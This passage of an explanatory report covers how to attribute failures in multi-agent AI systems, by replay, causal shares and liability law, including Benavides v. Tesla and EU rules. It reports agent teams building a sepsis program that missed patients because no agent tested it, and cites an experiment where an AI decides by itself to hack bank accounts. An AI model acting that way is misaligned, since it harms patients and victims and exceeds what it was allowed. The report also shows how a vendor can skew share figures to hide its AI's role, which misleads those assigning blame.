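On 62 failed runs, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 points over the placebo, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43. With their corrections, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five under the placebo. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and all five of its continuations failed, while three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

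Agreement with other investigators was a poor substitute for this test. GPT-6 Astra picked the most commonly chosen step more often than any other model, but it ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

Redrawing an agent's action shows whether the agent, as it is, might have avoided the failure by choosing again at that step. Substituting a better action shows whether a better decision there could have prevented the failure, so it can detect mistakes that the agent always makes. But someone has to decide what the better action is, and a successful repair does not prove that the original step was wrong, because a good action late in a run can make up for an earlier mistake. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the step they credit need not be the earliest cause.

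Methods that work from logs alone need no reruns, but they have to replace the experiment with assumptions or predictions. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, infer a causal graph from features of the logged steps and use Shapley values to weigh each agent's contribution. Their method found up to 36% of the decisive steps. Their guarantee that it recovers the true graph assumes, among other things, that causes are correlated with their effects. This can fail when one agent is good at correcting for another, as with Kennaway's controller. They also reverse the direction of data flow to get the direction of causation, but in their own example causation runs the same way as the data, from an agent that collects poor data to errors in the agent that analyses it.

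In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed. This method found the decisive step in 33% of the Who&When runs from hand-built teams and 50% of those from automatically assembled ones. Such a judgement predicts what a replay would show, so it is most useful for choosing which steps to replay. When Chen and colleagues reran their failed runs from steps a model had suggested, accuracy rose from 30% to 33%.

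### Causes outside the agents

A replay that varies only the agents' actions can attribute a failure only to the agents. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) shows how misleading this can be in a simulated payment system. The agents are simple deterministic programs, not language models, so every replay is exact. In one case, a customer's payment went through but the confirmation message was lost. The agent kept checking, saw no payment and passed the case on, and the merchant lost $28.

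Varying only the agent's actions attributes the full $28 loss to its decision not to ship the goods at the start, when it had no evidence that the customer had paid. Sharma's method can also restore lost or delayed messages. The agent would have handled the case perfectly if the messages had arrived properly, so the method attributes $14 to the lost confirmation and $14 to a mix-up in the order of messages from the bank. Fixing either fault would have prevented the loss.

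In 28% of the cases where message faults caused a loss, the effects of fixing them one at a time did not add up to the total. In the extreme case, either of two faults would have caused the loss alone, so fixing just one has no effect. For someone who only wants to know what to repair, Sharma recommends finding the smallest set of faults whose repair removes the loss. This took 2.3 replays per case on average, compared with 280 for Shapley values. The extra replays are worthwhile only if someone needs to divide the loss between the faults.

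Real teams also fail for reasons outside the agents' control. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and set aside 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents already in use. Where feasible, the system replays failures while varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If this does not isolate the cause, the system records several causes or marks the cause as unknown. This prevents developers from training a model to work around a broken tool.

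### What replay needs in practice

A replay has to start from the state the team was in, but a saved copy can omit part of that state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all 24 matched. Comparing copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, so a developer should first replay a run without changing anything and compare it with the original.

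Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to reproduce 71 failed runs by repeating the recorded actions. They reproduced 42 using the declared settings and 68 after resetting the random-number generator before every interaction. Most of the differences were only in the printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. But hidden differences can affect later actions. In one case, two replays had the same outputs, databases and test results but different login tokens. When Liu and Lu ran the same further program on both, only one replay could still change a playlist after logging out.

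Developers also need safe stand-ins for tools that act on the world, so that testing a refund decision a hundred times doesn't send a hundred refunds. Shah used only simulated tools and left the handling of real side effects to others. A stand-in can return recorded responses until the replay departs from the original run. After that, the agent may make a request that has no recorded response, and the stand-in has to generate a realistic one.

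Even with 100 continuations per step, an estimated failure rate near 50% can be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The failures that Canale and Soulis studied averaged 66 steps, so testing every step this way would take 6,600 continuations per failure. Starting with a few steps that look suspicious in the log would require far fewer, but could miss the real cause.

Finally, the replay must use the same model that failed. If the vendor has since updated the model, redrawing a step tests the new version's decisions. Even an unchanged model at its most predictable setting can give different answers when it runs on a provider's shared servers. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replays exactly. A firm that relies on a hosted model should at least record the version and measure how often an unedited replay repeats the original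 actions.

### When the fault lies in the team's organisation

Some failures don't come from a single bad step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and faulty system design did as much harm as individual models' errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates one way this happens.

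A single Claude agent and a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the result showed which goal the agents put first. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models.

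The manager had divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers tended to keep to their own. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. But developers usually want an agent to keep to its assigned part, and it can be unsafe for an agent to change other agents' work uninvited.

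Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. This does not prove that they caused it, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random and relied on a language model to identify them in the logs.

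Changing the team's organisation gives more direct evidence. When the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, the team's score rose by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. The specification alone raised the score by 15 points but did not make the agents test more. It probably just made them more cautious. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably close the gap.

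The explanation fits less well for the task of building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Teams scored 3 to 17 points lower than single agents on this task, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may behave differently in teams.

Step-by-step methods would struggle with the sepsis team. If we redrew one programmer's decision, the programmer would usually still keep to the assigned part, so few steps would show much effect. Suppose we substitute better actions instead, and any one of the nine agents could have prevented the failure by testing the whole program. The failure then required all nine to omit the test, so Shapley's formula gives each agent a ninth of the responsibility. Each also has a degree of responsibility of 1, because correcting that agent's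 omission alone would have been enough. A developer would not learn from either figure that the team needed a safety lead. To discover this, the developer has to vary the team's instructions and compare whole runs, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. A search limited to the agents' steps leaves out those instructions, which come from the people who set up the team.

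## Using shares to hold someone accountable

The nine Claude agents whose program missed sepsis cases cannot pay compensation or lose a medical licence. In a real hospital, people and firms would face those consequences. Deciding which people and firms takes more than a *causal share*, which measures how much an agent's action contributed to outcomes. *Fault* means falling short of a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care. *Liability* is a legal obligation to pay or accept a penalty. A *duty to answer* is an obligation to explain what happened and why.

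A person can cause harm, be at fault for it, have to pay for it or have to explain it, and some of these can be true without the others. A surgeon may cause a patient's death by triggering an allergy that nobody could have known about, without being at fault. An employer usually has to pay for harm caused by an employee's negligent driving on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The head of a clinic may have to explain the failure of software that a predecessor bought.

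### From a share of control to a share of the cost

Suppose a lender loses 1 million yuan on bad loans. An analyst reports that the vendor's AI had 30% of the control over loan amounts, so the lender bills the vendor for 300,000 yuan. The bill depends on four premises:

1. The 30% measures influence, not just correlation.
2. The AI's share of the variation across loans is also its share of this loss.
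3. Whoever contributed 30% of a loss has 30% of the fault for it.
4. People should pay in proportion to their fault.

The lender can test the first premise with an experiment or rely on a causal graph it has good reason to trust. A Shapley effect alone is not enough, because it can assign a 40.5% share to an officer whose figures nobody uses.

The second premise usually fails. The AI may account for 30% of the variation because it recommends large loans for excellent borrowers, and those loans are not the ones that went bad. The premise is more plausible if the outcome is the loss on each loan and the bill covers a whole year of lending. Even then, an AI that added the same loss to every loan would have a share of zero.

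One objection to the third premise is that fault depends on more than causal influence. If two cars collide at a junction where one had a green light and the other a red one, the collision required both cars, and their causal shares do not reflect which one had the red light. Fault can also change while influence stays the same. If the vendor warned in writing that its AI was unreliable for new businesses, and the lender used it for them anyway, the vendor is less at fault, but the AI influenced the loans just as much.

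The fourth premise is a matter of policy, and one reason to reject it is that payments affect who takes precautions. Suppose the vendor could prevent a loss of 100 by spending 5, while the lender would have to spend 40. If the vendor has to bear only 4% of the loss, it would pay less by doing nothing. Making the vendor pay the whole loss would give it a reason to spend the 5, whatever its share of the fault.

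A contract can replace the last three premises. If the vendor and the lender agreed before deployment to split losses by a stated measure, their agreement determines what each owes, and they only need to check that the analyst calculated the measure correctly.

### How courts divide a loss

Under *comparative fault*, a judge or jury assigns a percentage of the responsibility to each person or firm that contributed to an injury. How much each must then pay depends on local law. Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own percentage, so the injured person loses out if one of them has no money. Under *joint and several liability*, the injured person can collect the full amount from any one of the liable parties, which must then try to recover the others' portions and loses out if they can't pay.

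Suppose a crash causes a loss of 100, and a jury finds the driver 67% responsible and the car's manufacturer 33%:

| Who was injured | Rule | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander | Several liability | 33 |
| A bystander | Joint and several liability | Up to 100, with a claim against the driver for 67 |
| The driver | The driver's own percentage reduces the damages | 33 |
| The driver | Nobody mostly at fault can collect | 0 |

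The same finding of 33% can therefore cost the manufacturer anything from nothing to the entire loss.

### The verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury made this split in 2025. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo on April 25, 2019, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo survived with injuries. McGee had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

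McGee had settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but the jurors still had to give him a percentage. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that they found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. They set compensation at $129 million, made up of $59 million for the death of Benavides Leon and $70 million for Angulo. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owes only its own percentage:

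33% of $59 million + 33% of $70 million = $19.5 million + $23.1 million = $42.6 million

The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victims. Tesla therefore owes 74% of the $329 million the jury awarded, although it has 33% of the responsibility. Under the judgment, the plaintiffs collect none of McGee's $86.4 million portion of the compensation beyond whatever he paid in his settlement.

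The 33% may also affect the punitive damages. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation that remains after the reduction for comparative fault, or about $128 million. If the cap were three times the full compensation, it would be $387 million, and the award would stand.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis, noting that the jury found the driver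 primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

### What the jury weighed

According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs said the car should have had geofencing to stop drivers from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that the plaintiffs also argued Autopilot had detected the SUV without warning McGee. Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said no car on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

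Measured by explained variance, Tesla's design would have had a 0% share, however dangerous it was. Every 2019 Model S with the same software lacks the same features, so across trips in those cars, drivers, roads and luck explain all the variation in crashes.

In principle, an intervention could measure the design's effect by comparing crashes in cars with and without geofencing, while letting drivers respond to the difference. Their response matters because drivers may take risks when they rely on Autopilot. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that McGee testified he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Without it, he might have left the phone on the floor. Tesla calls the plaintiffs' evidence on this point speculation, and no log of the actual crash can show what he would have done.

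Even if the jurors had known the effect, they would still have needed a standard for what Tesla should have done to reach a verdict. Florida courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. The jurors also had to consider whether Tesla's warnings were adequate, and Bloom had noted that drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

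The jury also heard about Elon Musk's public statements, other Autopilot crashes and Tesla's handling of the crash data. The data handling cannot have contributed to the crash, because it came afterward. Tesla argues that this evidence was irrelevant and turned the jurors against the company, while Bloom found that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict.

The 67% and 33% did not come from a formula either. The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that the jury found both the defect and McGee's negligence to be legal causes of the harm. If removing either one would have prevented the crash, they had the same effect on whether it happened, and the unequal percentages reflect a judgement about how badly each party behaved.

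Other juries may judge differently. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, the jury did not blame Tesla at all, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Many cases never produce a percentage of blame. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, describes a suit over a 2023 crash in California that ended in a confidential settlement. The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to pursue claims that Tesla misled drivers, finding the name "Autopilot" itself "plausibly misleading".

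### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that score people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, so that firms can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

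Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

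The new Product Liability Directive comes sooner. It covers products that firms put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Individuals can use it to claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but a lender cannot use it to recover losses on bad loans. An injured person still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, with new help on proof:

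- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
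- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and logs will often be the best evidence for either side. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so a firm that keeps logs for only six months may have deleted the ones it needs for its defence.

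The directive does not let a manufacturer pay less because a third party also contributed to the damage. If a case like Benavides arose under it, Tesla would owe the bystanders full compensation for the damage the directive covers, and could then seek a contribution from the driver under national law. The driver's 67% share of responsibility would matter only for that contribution.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its data protection law requires anyone to calculate a share of control. The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role, but the explanation need not include a number. Data protection law comes closer to requiring a measurement, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly"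 on it, but the court did not set a percentage for "strongly". Comparative-fault rules like Florida's do require percentages, but of responsibility rather than control, and they leave the method to the jury.

### Whom people blame

Since jurors receive no formula, their intuitions about cause and blame matter. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested these intuitions with stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts to make money. In one version, the user tells it to hack the accounts. In another, the user asks only for money, and the AI decides on the hacking. In a third, the AI also sets the goal itself. About 160 people in the UK and the US each read one version and rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100:

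| Who chose what | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI the method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The ratings of cause in each row add up to well over 100, so people were not dividing a fixed total. In the first version, they thought that removing the user or removing the AI would reduce the chance of the theft about equally, yet they rated the user much higher on both cause and blame. They seem to judge cause by who made the decision as well as by what would have happened otherwise. It made little difference whether the AI chose only the method or also the goal.

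When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave instructions and the human carried them out, people consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even when the human and the AI performed the same action. Adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but not for the AI. A lawyer can therefore influence how much a jury blames the user by choosing whether to mention the developer. The stories were short and fictional, with every fact spelled out, so the results may not carry over to a long trial with disputed evidence.

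In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied blame from the overseer's side. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. An AI blocked the unsafe ones, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject every action. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

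People with only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. Having two actions instead of six made no detectable difference. Removing bad options therefore need not weaken an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a real choice remains. But decisions improved only in the group with one action, where the AI had in effect already decided.

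Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by adding a pseudo-choice, such as a second option that no sensible person would pick. The option to reject every action may have been a pseudo-choice in their experiment, since participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions. They argue that such oversight should not satisfy the AI Act. Article 14 supports them to the extent that it calls for effective oversight, because a reject button that cannot prevent the harm does not provide it.

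### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the risk for such overseers in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Much of the blame went to the pilots, who had to take over suddenly, with confusing information and little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

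In a smaller example, the managers blamed the cheese factory operator for the ruined milk, even though the operator's share was zero under the Responsibility Quantification model. The hacking experiments give Elish's idea mixed support. People blamed the human more when the roles were reversed, but in the original story they blamed the AI more whenever it had chosen the method itself.

A low share of explained variance does not prove that someone is in a moral crumple zone, since a reviewer who can veto decisions but seldom does also has a low share. The test is whether the person had the information, time and means to prevent the harm. By that test, McGee was not in a moral crumple zone, because he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. An overseer who could do nothing to prevent a crash would be in one if investigators looked no further than the overseer.

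### Choosing a measure for the purpose

A firm that wants to repair a system, split a bill or check its reviewers needs a different measure for each purpose:

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a failure | Rerun the case with one step or setting changed | How to divide the loss |
| Find where differences between cases come from | Intrinsic contributions | Agents that follow fixed rules or keep outcomes steady |
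| Split a cost between firms | Shapley division of the losses that interventions would prevent, with each firm counted once | Fault, unless the contract adds it |
| Check that oversight is real | The reviewer's response to planted errors | Rare problems that nobody thought to plant |
| Investigate one event | What each party could have changed, given what it knew | How often such events happen |

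A firm can check oversight by mixing faulty AI recommendations in with real ones, using a safeguard to stop the faulty ones before they take effect. If a reviewer catches none of 30, their true catch rate for such faults is probably below 10%. The firm should also count how many sound recommendations the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejects everything will catch every fault.

Requiring a minimum human share of control would not ensure that reviewers examine the cases. Suppose a regulator required the human share under the Responsibility Quantification model to be at least 20%. If the AI recommends approval in half of all cases, reviewers could meet the requirement without opening any files by reversing about 3% of its recommendations at random, which would add errors.

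### How to get the share you want

An analyst can also change a share without changing anybody's behaviour. In the toy loan case, the AI proposes 100 or 200, and the officer raises or lowers the proposal by 20%. Suppose a vendor wants its AI to look unimportant:

| What the vendor does | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Records the officer's adjustment and uses Shapley effects | 73% |
| Records the officer's final amount instead | 36% |
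| Records the final amount and uses proportional marginal effects | 0% |
| Records the adjustment, but tests only applicants for whom the AI proposes 190 or 210 | 6% |

All four figures are correct for the actions recorded and the applicants tested. The vendor could also list its AI's components as separate agents or leave itself, the developer, off the list of agents. A lender that wanted to shift blame onto the AI would make the opposite choices, such as testing applicants whose proposals differ as widely as possible.

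The best protection is for an auditor to settle the following points in writing before seeing any results:

- the outcome, its scale, and whether a high share reflects harm or just variation
- the cases to include, preferably a random sample from real use, with rejected applications and rare failures reported separately
- the agents, grouped by owner, and what to record as each agent's action
- the causal graph, with the evidence for each arrow
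- the measure, the rule for dividing interactions, and what would replace an absent agent
- the amount of sampling error at which two shares count as equal

Both sides in a dispute should see this plan before anyone opens the logs. If the auditor has to depart from it, perhaps because a log is incomplete, the report should give the reason and, where possible, the results under both versions. The auditor should publish the value for every group of agents (seven values for three agents) as well as the final shares, so that anyone who objects to equal splitting can work out the shares under another rule.
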